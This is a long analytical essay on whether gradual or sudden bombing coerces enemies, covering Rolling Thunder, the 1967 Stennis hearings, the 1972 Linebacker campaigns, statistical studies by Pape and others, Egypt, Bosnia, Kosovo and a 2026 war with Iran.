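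Belief in American impatience helped keep North Vietnam in the war. In Pape's terms, it raised p(B), the leaders' estimate of their chance of winning, and they openly said they were relying on that impatience. If they had been certain that the United States would fight for twenty years, some of them might have preferred a compromise. The arrival of American troops partly tested their belief. Le Duan saw it as proof of greater American determination, and he responded by setting a target of killing 40,000 to 50,000 Americans over the next few years. He planned to wear down the American will to fight, which suggests he did not think it was already gone.

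Not everyone in the party agreed with Le Duan. In *Hanoi's War*, Nguyen (2012) identifies him and his deputy Le Duc Tho as the driving force behind party policy. In earlier work cited by Asselin, Nguyen argued that others wanted a diplomatic settlement to protect what the revolution had already gained. An East German diplomat reported in April 1965 that some Vietnamese comrades had begun to rethink their position on negotiations. These people might have been open to American pressure, but they did not control policy. By 1965 Ho Chi Minh and General Vo Nguyen Giap, the best-known moderates, had largely ceremonial roles, and in 1967–68 the leadership purged officials it considered pro-Soviet.

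Hanoi's position softened once while the bombing was increasing. In January 1967 its foreign minister, Nguyen Duy Trinh, told an Australian journalist that talks would be possible if the Americans stopped bombing the North permanently and unconditionally. He no longer demanded that American troops leave first. By then the bombing was holding back the economy, rice was short and the war in the South had reached a stalemate, so military pressure may well have contributed. But the concession changed only the conditions for starting talks. The Central Committee reaffirmed its war aims the same month, and by the end of the year the leaders had decided to break the stalemate with the Tet Offensive.

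Former officials discussed some of these questions with McNamara in Hanoi in June 1997, and he and his co-authors published an account in *Argument Without End* (1999). General Dang Vu Hiep told the Americans that local commanders had ordered the attack on Pleiku, and that it was unrelated to McGeorge Bundy's visit or Kosygin's. If so, Washington began its campaign of signals by responding to an attack that Hanoi had not meant as a signal. Tran Quang Co, a retired deputy foreign minister, said that the bombing had united the Vietnamese people as never before. The Vietnamese participants were elderly men defending their own side's decisions under a government that still treated the war as its founding triumph. Hiep's account of Pleiku fits Asselin's finding that Hanoi struggled to control the southern guerrillas, but Co's claim is harder to test and is what his government would have wanted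 him to say.

The clearest evidence that North Vietnam read restraint as weakness comes from the end of the campaign. When Johnson stopped the bombing on 1 November 1968, Hanoi considered the halt unconditional, although Washington believed it had obtained several assurances in return. According to Asselin, North Vietnam's leaders took the halt as a sign that Johnson was desperate to end the war and calm his critics at home. Encouraged, they resolved again to drive out the Americans and overthrow the government in Saigon.

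## Would an early, heavy attack have worked?

Many of the officers who ran Rolling Thunder believed it failed because Johnson took three years over an attack they would have finished in weeks. Nobody can test this directly, because Johnson did not order such an attack in 1965. The evidence suggests that an early, heavy attack would have done more damage with fewer American losses, but would probably not have made Hanoi give up the South.

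### The airmen's case

In February 1965 the Joint Chiefs proposed a three-phase campaign to destroy most of the 94 listed targets in eleven weeks. Drew reports that General John McConnell, who had just succeeded LeMay as Air Force chief of staff, wanted to do it in 28 days. LeMay and Admiral Sharp also favoured a campaign of a few weeks, according to Clodfelter's chapter *The Air Wars in Vietnam*.

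The argument for a fast attack depended on conditions that lasted only a few months. At the start of 1965 North Vietnam's air defences were still weak, and most of its fuel was in large tanks. A sudden attack could have hit North Vietnam's aircraft and fuel before anyone moved them, and mines could have closed Haiphong before Soviet ships delivered the weapons that later shot down many Americans.

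The airmen also expected the shock to affect Hanoi's decisions. They believed that the threat of nuclear bombing had made the Soviet Union back down in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that a small, poor country would surely do the same. But Moscow only had to remove some missiles from Cuba, while Hanoi would have had to give up on reunifying Vietnam.

For a few weeks McNamara supported part of this programme. On 1 July 1965 he proposed mining Haiphong and the other harbours and destroying the road and rail bridges between China and Hanoi. The Joint Chiefs agreed and wanted to add North Vietnam's war supplies, especially fuel, as targets. By 20 July, after a trip to Saigon, he had dropped the idea. Drew calls this reversal one of the great mysteries of McNamara's time in office. When the Chiefs asked later that year for strikes on fuel and power plants, Washington refused because it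 considered such strikes a dangerous escalation, according to the Pentagon Papers.

Sharp never changed his mind. "Our air power did not fail us; it was the decision makers," he wrote in his memoir, *Strategy for Defeat*.

General Momyer had more recent evidence that heavy attacks could weaken the defences, but the effect lasted only about three months. In the spring of 1967 Johnson let American aircraft attack several airfields, and they shot down many of the fighters sent against them. In June, Thompson reports, the Air Force flew about 1,500 attack sorties into the heavily defended area around Hanoi and the railway to China and lost only two aircraft to the defences. Momyer told senators in August that "we have driven the MiGs out of the sky for all practical purposes". But on 23 August two MiG-21s came up behind an American formation and destroyed two F-4s in a single pass.

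### The Stennis hearings

The airmen took their case to Congress that August. The Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee, under John Stennis, held closed hearings from 9 to 29 August and published its findings two days later as *Air War Against North Vietnam* (1967). The subcommittee questioned McNamara and ten generals and admirals. The senators were hardly neutral. They had heard that McNamara wanted to cut back the bombing, and they meant to stop him. Stuart Symington had been the first secretary of the Air Force, and Howard Cannon was a major general in its reserve.

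The officers argued that the long delays had given North Vietnam time to build its defences and disperse its fuel. They all considered closing Haiphong the most important step still open to the United States. McConnell said that without the bombing, Hanoi could have nearly doubled the communist forces in the South, and the United States might have needed 800,000 more troops. The subcommittee also heard that during that year's four-day Tet truce, North Vietnam had moved supplies that would have taken at least 38 days to move under air attack.

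McNamara testified on 25 August. He set out to show that Johnson had not withheld much of importance. The military's target list then contained 427 targets. The Joint Chiefs had recommended attacking 359 of these, and Johnson had authorised strikes on 302, or roughly 85 per cent. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 b* gives McNamara's breakdown of the other 57:

| Recommended but not authorised | Number |
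|---|---|
| Targets the Chiefs themselves considered of little value | 7 |
| Fuel sites holding less than 6 per cent of the remaining storage capacity | 9 |
| Lesser targets in populated, heavily defended areas | 25 |
| More significant targets in such areas | 4 |
| Ports | 3 |
| Airfields | 4 |
| Targets near the Chinese border | 5 |

These figures made Johnson look more permissive than he had been. He had approved sixteen targets just before the hearings and thirteen more during them. Without those 29, the proportion approved would have been nearer three-quarters. Authorised targets also did not always stay out of action, since crews often lacked permission to strike them again after the North Vietnamese had repaired them. And the count gave Haiphong, which handled about 4,700 of the 5,800 tons North Vietnam imported each day, the same weight as a minor fuel dump.

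McNamara had a stronger argument that more bombing would achieve little. American aircraft had already put about 85 per cent of North Vietnam's generating capacity out of action. But one power station in Alexandria, Virginia, produced five times as much electricity as all of North Vietnam's plants had before the bombing, and some 2,000 diesel generators could meet the country's essential needs. He saw nothing in the North Vietnamese leaders' past behaviour to suggest that "they can be bombed to the negotiating table". He thought their willingness to continue depended on how the ground war in the South was going.

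The subcommittee rejected almost all of this. It concluded that Johnson's policy "has not done the job" and that civilian officials had "shackled the true potential of airpower". It recommended closing Haiphong, striking every significant military target and attacking the routes from China more heavily. Where McNamara and the officers disagreed, it thought logic and prudence required deferring to the officers, because they were unanimous. But the officers shared a doctrine and a chain of command, so they could easily all have been wrong.

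The recommendations were also milder than the airmen's plans of 1965. No witness asked to use B-52s against the cities or the crowded delta around them. McConnell, who had supported B-52 attacks in the delta in 1965, pointed out that the defences had become much stronger. No one proposed overthrowing the government in Hanoi either. Thompson observes that, apart from closing Haiphong, the senators were offering little more than another gradual escalation.

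Johnson denied any deep division among his advisers, then over the following months authorised most of the 57 targets the officers had asked for. By the end of November he was preparing to announce that McNamara would leave the Defense Department. He still refused to close Haiphong, which was the subcommittee's main recommendation. The new strikes produced no concession from Hanoi, but they were a poor test of the subcommittee's advice because they left the port open and ran into the autumn monsoon. Attack sorties had already fallen from 11,634 in August to 8,540 in September.

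### Could heavier bombing have cut the supplies?

Because North Vietnam imported nearly all its heavy weapons, an early attack would have had to stop the imports or their movement south to work. McNamara told the senators that the forces in the South needed only 15 tons a day from outside, and Clodfelter puts the figure at 34. Either amount was less than one per cent of what North Vietnam imported.

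McNamara argued that North Vietnam could import enough supplies even if its ports were closed. He estimated that it could bring in 14,000 tons a day, including 8,400 by land and inland waterway. If the ports were closed and bombing halved the land and waterway traffic, 4,200 tons a day would still arrive, which was more than 70 per cent of current imports. Only about 550 tons a day had to be military equipment. In February 1967 Defense Department analysts had estimated that an unrestrained air offensive combined with mining would reduce import capacity from 17,200 tons a day to 7,200, still well above the 5,700 tons that North Vietnam was importing.

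Sharp had seen studies of this kind and told the senators, "I frankly do not believe it." He was right to be wary, because they described the transport network of 1967, which North Vietnam had improved under the bombing. The network of early 1965 could probably have carried less. North Vietnam also needed thousands of tons of foreign ammunition for its anti-aircraft guns, so closing Haiphong early would have made later raids safer even if the guerrillas in the South never ran short of supplies.

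The objection that the guerrillas needed few supplies is harder to answer. In August 1965 the Joint Chiefs themselves wrote that the quantity of goods the communists sent south "is primarily a function of their own choosing". If so, a campaign that destroyed most of the supplies in North Vietnam might still have left enough for the guerrillas in the South.

Critics of the airmen also point out that American aircraft eventually hit most of the targets on the list. By October 1968, according to reports that Drew cites, bombing had destroyed 77 per cent of North Vietnam's ammunition depots, over 60 per cent of its fuel storage, nearly 60 per cent of its power plants and more than half its major bridges. That North Vietnam kept fighting is good evidence that the targets were less vital than the airmen had thought, but weaker evidence that a faster campaign would have failed. A country that loses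 its depots one at a time can restock between raids, but it might not be able to if it lost them all in a month.

The first raids are a reason to doubt that American aircraft could have destroyed everything in a month. In the reprisals of February 1965, they flew 267 sorties against 491 buildings, destroying 47 and damaging 22. Fighter crews had trained mainly to drop nuclear weapons, which did not have to land very close. When Rolling Thunder began, only half their bombs fell within about 750 feet of the target, and it took several years to halve that distance. An early attack would have faced the weakest defences, but the crews would have carried it out when their bombing was least accurate.

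The weather would have been bad too. The subcommittee noted that the north-east monsoon sharply reduced bombing from mid-October to April. A 28-day campaign ordered in February 1965 would have fallen entirely within that period. B-52s could have bombed through the clouds by radar, but that would have been more provocative and would probably have killed more civilians. If the fighters had waited until May for clear skies, the attack would have been less of a surprise, and the first Soviet missile sites were already under construction by then.

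### What bombing was supposed to win

Drew, an Air Force colonel, ran the service's air power research institute, so he had no obvious wish to excuse the civilians. But he concluded that no evidence justified believing that a different campaign in 1965 would have succeeded. He thought the Chiefs kept offering Johnson the same plan because their doctrine, designed for all-out war against industrial enemies, gave them no other. In Drew's view, both the Chiefs and the civilians misjudged the war. The civilians saw it as one front in a worldwide communist campaign and hoped for a compromise, but it had many features of a civil war, which compromise rarely ends.

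Clodfelter (2015), in *The Limits of Airpower or the Limits of Strategy*, puts more weight on the conflict between Johnson's aims. He distinguishes positive objectives, which a government can achieve only by using force, from negative ones, which it can achieve only by limiting force. Johnson's positive objective was a secure South Vietnam, and his negative ones included keeping China out of the war and protecting his domestic programme. Every increase in the bombing that might have helped secure South Vietnam also put these negative objectives at risk.

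This explains why Johnson rejected the airmen's plan, but it does not show that the plan would have failed. Clodfelter thinks it would have, because no amount of bombing could have kept the Saigon government in power and because the Viet Cong could have fought on without Hanoi. Historians who see the insurgency as Hanoi's creation would dispute the second point, but they would still have to explain how a month of bombing in the North would have given South Vietnam a government that its own army would fight for.

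In a 1990 article, *Coercive Air Power in the Vietnam War*, Robert Pape argued more generally that bombing coerces by denying the enemy military success, and that it can do very little of this against guerrillas who live among the population and choose when to fight. In his account, the Americans tried threatening North Vietnam's industry, then cutting its supply lines, then destroying the industry, and none of these reduced Hanoi's chance of winning in the South.

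The airmen could answer that the war did not stay small. According to Clodfelter's chapter, the communists stockpiled supplies in the South for big attacks such as the Tet Offensive, and an early blockade might have kept those stockpiles low. That could have limited the war's growth and helped American troops, but it would have fallen well short of making Hanoi give up.

### The comparison with 1972

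President Nixon came closer than Johnson to doing what the airmen wanted. At the end of March 1972 North Vietnam launched the Easter Offensive, invading the South with more than 100,000 troops, Soviet tanks and heavy artillery. Nixon mined Haiphong and, on 10 May, began a bombing campaign called Linebacker. By late October the two sides had nearly agreed on a settlement, and Nixon ended the campaign. After the talks broke down he ordered a second campaign, Linebacker II, which lasted from 18 to 29 December. The two sides initialled a peace agreement on 23 January 1973.

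Many air commanders concluded that the same bombing would have won the war in 1965. Nixon thought something similar. He said on television in 1988 that his greatest mistake as president was not Watergate but his failure to bomb this way in 1969. But much more than the intensity of the bombing had changed since Rolling Thunder:

| | 1965 | 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Communist forces in the South | Mainly guerrillas who fought seldom and needed little from outside | A regular army that needed fuel, shells and spare parts |
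| American terms | Hanoi to end infiltration and the insurgency | A ceasefire in place and the return of prisoners |
| China and the Soviet Union | Rivals for influence in Hanoi, and possible entrants into the war | Both seeking better relations with Washington |
| Haiphong | Open | Mined |
| Bombs | Unguided | Laser-guided bombs available to fighters |
| B-52s | Kept away from the North | Used against Hanoi and Haiphong |
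| Weather | Campaign began during the monsoon | Campaign began just before the best flying months |

Drew and Clodfelter both consider the change in the ground war especially important, because an army with tanks and heavy guns finally made North Vietnam's bridges and supply lines worth destroying. Clodfelter thinks bombing the invading army inside South Vietnam mattered at least as much as the raids on the North, because it threatened the force Hanoi needed to win.

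Nixon also asked for much less than Johnson, who had demanded that Hanoi stop the war. Nixon wanted to withdraw, recover American prisoners and give Saigon a reasonable chance of surviving for a while. He offered a ceasefire that let North Vietnamese soldiers keep their positions in the South, and North Vietnam dropped its demand that President Thieu resign. Hanoi could accept Nixon's offer without giving up the benefit it hoped to win (B in Pape's formula), and South Vietnam fell two years later.

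Nixon's diplomacy made the heavier bombing less dangerous. China wanted American recognition, and the Soviet Union wanted an arms treaty and American wheat, so both largely let him act as he chose against their ally, North Vietnam. Johnson had no such bargain available in 1965.

Guided bombs made a large difference against small, strong targets. In August 1967 the Air Force sent 36 fighters with 3,000-pound unguided bombs against Hanoi's Paul Doumer Bridge, and Thompson credits them with destroying one of its nineteen rail spans. In 1972 fighters could destroy a bridge with a few laser-guided bombs, though darkness and bad weather still hampered such attacks.

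The airmen can fairly claim one item in the table, the mining of Haiphong, which they had wanted for years. Nobody can measure what the mining contributed, because everything changed at about the same time. However, the 1972 campaign offers little evidence that a fast attack would have worked. The first Linebacker was heavier and less restricted than Rolling Thunder, but it was not a sudden blow that made Hanoi give in. It lasted more than five months, about twice as long as the Chiefs' eleven-week plan and six times as long as McConnell's.

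### Did the December bombing change the settlement?

Linebacker II looks more like the short, violent campaign the airmen had wanted in 1965. B-52s bombed targets in Hanoi for the first time, and American aircraft dropped 20,000 tons of bombs in eleven days. North Vietnam shot down fifteen B-52s and reported 1,623 civilian deaths. On 27 December Nixon heard that Hanoi was ready to resume talks on 8 January. He demanded 2 January instead, with a time limit and no reopening of points already settled. Hanoi accepted the next day, and the bombing stopped the day after. Nixon told an aide that the North Vietnamese "can't take bombing any longer."

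Clodfelter doubts that the raids achieved so much, because the January agreement differed little from the one Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had negotiated in October. South Vietnam had blocked the October agreement, and Thieu was furious to learn that the Americans had agreed to leave North Vietnamese troops in his country. On this view, Nixon was bombing Hanoi partly to convince Thieu that he would defend South Vietnam later. Nixon also told Thieu that Congress would probably cut off all money for the South if he refused to sign. Clodfelter leaves open whether Thieu gave way because of the bombing or the ultimatum.

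But the October text may be the wrong comparison. The new Congress was due to meet in early January and might have ended funding for the war. Without the raids, Hanoi could have waited for that and then got better terms or avoided an agreement altogether. If so, the bombing did affect the outcome, by bringing North Vietnam back to an agreement it had already been willing to sign. Getting Hanoi to accept a date and a draft was still much easier than getting it to abandon its war aims, which Rolling Thunder was meant to do.

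### What speed alone would have needed

An early attack could have coerced Hanoi by making its leaders fear what came next, but destroying all 94 targets in a month would have used up most of what the United States was prepared to threaten. The leaders would have had to give in while some targets were still standing, or fear something worse afterwards. Neither was likely, because Washington had assured them that it would not overthrow them, and they already seem to have expected to lose their cities.

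The attack could instead have worked by weakening the Viet Cong. The guerrillas, who were winning in early 1965, would have had to run short of essential supplies before the Saigon government fell. That would have required small stocks in the South and the near closure of the routes from China. Hanoi would then have had to order the southern insurgents to stop, and they would have had to obey. Some of this is possible, but the low supply figures count against it, and the same quarrelling generals would still have been in charge in Saigon after a respite of a few months.

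China would also have had to stay out of the war. Drew thinks the Americans probably exaggerated the danger of Chinese intervention, because the fighting in the South was hundreds of miles from the Chinese border, American aircraft would have attacked any Chinese army's supplies along the whole route, and China's air force was second-rate at best. An incident Thompson describes seems to support Drew. On 21 August 1967 two Navy bombers strayed into China in a storm, and Chinese fighters shot them down. Beijing went no further than accusing Johnson and Kosygin of a conspiracy.

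By 1967, however, China had watched the Americans bomb North Vietnam for more than two years without invading it. In early 1965 Chinese leaders had no such record to go on, and they might have taken a sudden B-52 assault for the start of an invasion. Drew's points also concern how well a Chinese army would have fought more than whether China would have sent one. China sent troops to North Vietnam even under gradual bombing. A faster campaign might have brought them in sooner, and American bombers would then have been attacking railways and airfields with Chinese soldiers on them.

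## Does gradually widened bombing fail as a rule?

Rolling Thunder alone cannot show what gradual bombing usually achieves, because so much else worked against it. Political scientists have compared it with dozens of other air campaigns. They mostly agree that bombing is most likely to coerce an opponent who already expects to lose on the ground, but they have hardly tested whether the pace of the bombing matters. The few slowly widened campaigns that scholars have studied closely had different results. Egypt did not give in to Israel in 1970, but Yugoslavia gave up control of Kosovo to NATO in 1999.

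### Pape's forty cases

The best-known comparison, Pape's *Bombing to Win* (1996), lists 33 attempts to coerce an opponent by strategic bombing or the threat of it, from the German raids on Britain in 1917 to the Gulf War of 1991. Pape split some of them where conditions changed partway through, for a total of 40 cases.

Pape rated each case on two scales. Civilian vulnerability was the danger to the population, rated "high" if at least 1 per cent might die despite the best precautions. Military vulnerability was how far the target's leaders doubted that they could take or hold the disputed territory, rated "high" if they could not be sure of it even with extra effort. He predicted that conventional bombing would succeed only when military vulnerability was high or very high, but that nuclear threats would work through civilian vulnerability.

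His predictions were right in 37 of the 40 cases. These are the success rates, counted from his list:

| | Military vulnerability high or very high | Military vulnerability medium or low |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional bombing | 12 of 15 succeeded | 0 of 21 succeeded |
| Nuclear attack or threat | 2 of 2 succeeded | 2 of 2 succeeded |

In the conventional cases, the success rate was one third whether or not civilian vulnerability was high. In all three cases that Pape predicted wrongly, he expected a government to concede and it fought on, as Germany did in 1945.

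Pape calculated that coin flips would match this record less than once in a thousand tries. That is a weak test, because 24 of the 40 attempts failed, so predicting failure every time would have been right 60 per cent of the time. The contrast between 12 out of 15 and none out of 21 is more impressive.

### His argument against going slowly

Pape wrote that "risk strategies," which apply pressure gradually, "will fail" with conventional weapons because they are weaker versions of punishment. He gave three reasons, and the evidence from North Vietnam supports some more strongly than others.

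He argued that an attacker gains nothing by sparing targets to keep a threat in reserve, because conventional bombs do their damage so slowly that even an all-out campaign always leaves something to threaten. This is convincing for a country the size of wartime Germany, but North Vietnam had so little industry that American bombers could have run out of factories to threaten.

Pape also thought that a slow pace gives the target time to adapt, and North Vietnam's buried fuel tanks and growing air defences support this view. He made an exception for a country that cannot replace what it loses, such as Iraq in the autumn of 1990, when an embargo had cut off its arms imports.

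He also argued that restraint makes the threat less believable, because the target attributes the restraint to political limits on the attacker and concludes that the bombing will never get much worse. North Vietnam's leaders did see such limits, but they still prepared to lose their cities.

Pape's 40 cases cannot show whether gradual campaigns failed more often than sudden ones against similar opponents, because he did not rate how quickly each campaign grew. He treated risk as a weaker form of punishment and combined the two in his rating of civilian vulnerability.

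### A larger statistical test

Horowitz and Reiter (2001), in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, examined every attempt to coerce by air power between 1917 and 1999 that they could identify. Of the 53 they found, 19 succeeded and 34 failed, according to a passage quoted in The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013). That is a success rate of 36 per cent.

Horowitz and Reiter used a probit model, which estimates how each of several factors changes the chance of a yes-or-no outcome while holding the others constant. They found that coercion was more likely to work when the target's military was more vulnerable. Neither civilian vulnerability nor the target's type of government had an effect. Attackers were less likely to succeed when they demanded a change of leadership.

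This supports Pape's main finding with a larger sample and a stricter method, although many of the cases must be the same. It also adds evidence that the size of the demand matters. But none of the hypotheses concerned pace, and no later study seems to have measured it across many campaigns.

The pace of escalation would be hard to measure across wars. In Rolling Thunder, for example, the number of sorties grew much faster than the range of sensitive targets. A researcher would have to decide which of these to measure, then find comparable records for dozens of other wars.

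### What the critics dispute

Both studies mostly cover governments that refused to give in to a threat. Gurantz (2022), in *Does punishment work?*, argues that this biases the results. A government that concedes to a threat of bombing never appears in a list of bombing campaigns, so the list mostly contains governments that cared enough to resist. On this view, scholars have concluded that punishment fails by studying the cases where it was most likely to fail.

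Pape made this problem worse by leaving out disputes in which the target had little to lose. In 1934, for example, British aircraft bombed Quteibi tribesmen in Aden to make them pay a fine of five hundred dollars and hand over some criminals. Pape thought he could learn little from such cases, because a target may accept a trivial demand under little pressure. But Karl Mueller, another critic cited by Gurantz, notes that the United States usually uses coercive air power when the stakes are not vital. Pape's findings may therefore be too pessimistic about small demands.

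Pape also excluded cases in which the threat was very vague or the target may not have noticed it. He acknowledged that this could have the opposite effect, making risk strategies look more effective than they are, since the threats he left out were probably the least credible.

Mace, an Air Force intelligence officer, disputes Pape's case histories in an article also called *Bombing to Win* (2022). He points out that Germany did not surrender until the Red Army held Berlin, so the prospect of defeat had not coerced it. Pape, however, had already counted Germany in 1945 as one of his failures. Mace also thinks Japan surrendered because it was punished with firebombing, mines that cut off imports, and finally the atomic bombs. Japan's surrender cannot settle the argument, because by August 1945 its cities and its armed forces were both in a hopeless position.

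Mace's better point is that Pape judged bombing too much in isolation. The raids on German cities made the Luftwaffe keep fighters at home, which helped the Allied armies at the front. A campaign that looks like failed punishment can therefore contribute to denial. Heather Venable and Sebastian Lukasik also noted in a 2021 essay for War on the Rocks that historians have kept revising their accounts of these campaigns.

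The rating of military vulnerability causes a more basic problem, because "very high" means that the target is almost certain to lose the territory. Governments in that position can be expected to concede often, and their concessions do not show that bombing put them there. Poland in 1939 and the Netherlands in 1940 both count as successes for coercive air power, but the German army was already overrunning both countries. Pape accepted that air power alone might not explain every outcome. His results are better evidence that governments concede when they expect to lose than that bombing can make them expect to lose.

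### Egypt and Bosnia

Huggins, an Air Force major, wrote his thesis, *Airpower and Gradual Escalation* (2000), the year after the Kosovo campaign, which seemed to contradict what American officers had believed about gradual bombing since Vietnam. To examine the question of pace, he compared Rolling Thunder with Israel's bombing of Egypt in 1969–70 and NATO's operations over Bosnia in 1992–95. Circumstances led commanders to escalate gradually in both later campaigns, though they had not meant to.

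Huggins drew on Schelling's work to conclude that gradual pressure requires real bargaining between the two sides, close coordination of force with diplomacy, and a deep understanding of the opponent. He blamed the failures in Vietnam and Egypt on the Cold War and on American and Israeli mistakes, and judged that NATO's approach in Bosnia had worked.

Israel captured the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt in 1967. In the War of Attrition that followed, Egypt shelled the Israeli troops there, and Israel bombed Egypt to make it stop. A ceasefire was a substantial demand because it would have left Israel holding Egyptian land. Pape counts the campaign as a failure because the raids neither stopped Egypt's operations nor reduced Israeli casualties. In early 1970 Israel began bombing deeper inside Egypt, and the Soviet Union sent missile crews and pilots to defend Egypt in response. The fighting ended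 that summer, after the superpowers stepped in.

Bosnia is harder to classify. For more than two years, NATO policed the airspace and carried out occasional small strikes without ending the civil war. In 1995 it launched a much heavier campaign, Operation Deliberate Force, and the Bosnian Serbs and their patron, President Slobodan Milosevic of Serbia, agreed to negotiate. Huggins calls Deliberate Force a model for future gradual campaigns, but an opponent of gradualism could equally argue that NATO got results only after it abandoned the gradual approach.

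Pape thinks the ground war decided the outcome in Bosnia. In *Hammer and Anvil* (2022), he describes about 100,000 Croat and Bosnian Muslim troops attacking a Bosnian Serb army of 50,000 while NATO bombed the Serbs' command posts, units and supply bridges. If the Serbs massed to stop the offensive, aircraft could hit them, and if they dispersed, they could not hold their lines. NATO did not bomb Belgrade, the Serbian capital. South Vietnam's army could not have launched such an offensive in 1965, and the Viet Cong seldom had to defend fixed positions.

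### Kosovo in 1999

On 24 March 1999, NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to make Milosevic accept its terms for Kosovo, a Serbian province whose population was mostly Albanian. It started with limited attacks, then added aircraft and new kinds of targets as he held out. According to Talmadge's *After the strike*, NATO used about ten times as many planes as it had forecast, for about ten times as long. In June, Milosevic gave up control of the province.

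This is the strongest counterexample to the claim that gradual bombing always fails. It also went against what Pape had written three years earlier, that risk strategies would fail and that governments were especially unlikely to surrender their own territory.

Pape acknowledges that Kosovo may be the one case in a century when punishing civilians had a coercive effect, but he thinks it more likely that Milosevic gave in because he feared an invasion. NATO was widening roads in Albania, placing more than 35,000 combat troops on Kosovo's borders and calling up tens of thousands of reserves. The bombing had killed about 500 Serbian civilians, a low figure by historical standards, and NATO was attacking fewer and fewer new strategic targets. In *Lessons in the limits of airpower*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, NATO's former official historian also stresses the importance of ground forces.

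Some of Pape's evidence is weaker than it looks. He quotes Viktor Chernomyrdin, a former Russian prime minister, who said on 8 June that NATO had planned a ground operation in case the peace plan was not carried out. But Milosevic had already accepted the peace plan on 3 June. The remark shows that the threat mattered while the two sides argued over how to carry out the plan, but it does not show why Milosevic had accepted it.

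Even if Pape is right about Milosevic's motives, Kosovo complicates his theory. NATO never invaded, so on his account Milosevic gave in to the threat of an invasion. A risk strategy is also supposed to work through fear of future harm, but here the harm was military defeat rather than the loss of more power stations. Pape had allowed in 1996 that an attacker could in principle threaten denial this way, but thought it hardly ever happened. Johnson could not easily have made such a threat against North Vietnam, given his assurances to Hanoi and his fear of China.

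The four gradual campaigns differed in much more than their pace:

| Campaign | Main demand | Danger on the ground | Outside help for the target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Vietnam, 1965–68 | Stop supporting the war in the South | No threat to invade the North; guerrillas in the South could avoid battle | Large Soviet and Chinese aid | Refused |
| Egypt, 1969–70 | Stop attacking Israeli troops in Sinai | Egypt could keep fighting | Soviet missile crews and pilots | Refused until the superpowers stepped in |
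| Bosnia, 1992–95 | Accept a negotiated division of territory | An offensive by about 100,000 troops | No great power fought for the Bosnian Serbs | Conceded |
| Kosovo, 1999 | Give up control of a province | NATO troops gathering on the borders | Russian diplomacy, but no comparable military aid | Conceded |

### A heavy opening: Iran in 2026

The war on Iran began with the kind of attack American airmen had wanted to make in 1965. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026). The opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and many other senior officials and commanders.

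The Iranian government survived and attacked shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil and gas. By mid-July, after at least two ceasefires, the two sides were exchanging strikes again and President Donald Trump had reimposed a naval blockade (Shi, *US-Iran war*, 2026). Some analysts were already comparing the war to Vietnam. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) observed that month that the bombing had neither toppled the regime nor made it capitulate politically.

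In *Will Iran Turn Into a Forever War?*, Ray Takeyh (2026), an Iran specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, blamed gradual escalation and called its record since Vietnam "one of repeated failure". He argued that those who use it underestimate how much an enemy can absorb, and that Iran's rulers would endure more than the Americans because they were fighting for survival. His main example was Trump's threat in July to destroy one bridge or power plant each time Iran fired on a ship in the strait. That threat resembles McGeorge Bundy's 1965 plan to tie the bombing to Viet Cong violence.

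Takeyh's description fits July much better than February. The February strikes killed Iran's leader on the first day, which is not gradual escalation, and Iran had already withstood that blow when Trump began threatening bridges one at a time in July.

Michael Schmitt, a law professor, saw almost the opposite problem in *Strategic Attack on Iran* (August 2026). He judged that the powerful opening strikes failed to coerce Iran because its decentralised leadership quickly adapted to Khamenei's death. After those strikes, the attacker could "only promise more of what it has already done" (quoted in Small Wars Journal, 2026), which Iran had shown it could survive. Schelling had warned of the same danger, arguing that the power to hurt works best when held in reserve.

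Schmitt accepted part of the airmen's case. He thought the Americans had failed to follow up their fast, large first strikes, which gave Iran time to recover. But he also explained that more bombing might achieve little, because Iran needed only a small force to make a believable threat to a few ships, and that was enough to keep ships away from the strait. Similarly, the guerrillas in South Vietnam had been hard to starve of supplies because they needed so few to keep going.

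The war had not ended by early December. The two governments signed a memorandum of understanding in June, but talks on a final settlement had stalled, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) on 7 December. They were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the first weeks. On 4 December, a senior Iranian official called the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable, CBS News' *Live Updates* reported. Trump was relying on the blockade and argued that he needed neither more bombing nor a deal. Schmitt, in *The Iran War* (November 2026), judged that the United States had won nearly every engagement but was losing the war.

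The Iran campaign is still weak evidence about how the pace of bombing affects its success. The Kosovo campaign looked like a failure after its first month, and the Iranian government might yet concede. Its public defiance is little evidence against this, since a government preparing to compromise would also want to sound firm. Success is also hard to define because Trump's aims have changed. One analyst cited by Small Wars Journal argues that the strikes have contained Iran's military power indefinitely, which would be a more limited success. The effect of pace is hard to isolate because the bombing has been sudden, intermittent and gradual at different times, and the blockade has added separate pressure.

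Strikes on more than 1,000 targets in a day and the death of the supreme leader did not make Iran give in within weeks. Heavy bombing at the start of a war may work against other governments, but it is not enough by itself.

### What predicts the result better than pace

The best predictor of whether bombing will coerce a target is whether the target expects to lose on the ground. Both statistical studies support this, and it fits Bosnia and perhaps Kosovo. Bombing can contribute by hurting an army that has to mass and resupply, but it usually takes another army, or the threat of one, to force the enemy to do so.

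The size of the demand also matters, as Horowitz and Reiter's finding about leadership change shows most directly. The pattern is less consistent among the gradual campaigns, because Milosevic gave up a whole province while Egypt refused a ceasefire. The outcome probably depends on what the target would lose by agreeing, including its hold on power. Milosevic, for example, could lose Kosovo and remain president.

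Stakes are harder to use as a predictor, because outsiders often learn how much a government cares only by watching what it endures. Pape objects that neither side's interest in South Vietnam changed between 1968, when Hanoi refused American terms, and 1972, when it accepted them. This counts against the idea that stakes alone decide the outcome, but Nixon had also asked for much less than Johnson.

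The evidence on outside supply comes only from individual cases. Soviet help let Egypt and North Vietnam rebuild their defences while the bombing continued, and neither Milosevic nor the Bosnian Serbs had a comparable supplier. Such help also makes a slow pace worse for the attacker, because the target can use the time to import new weapons.

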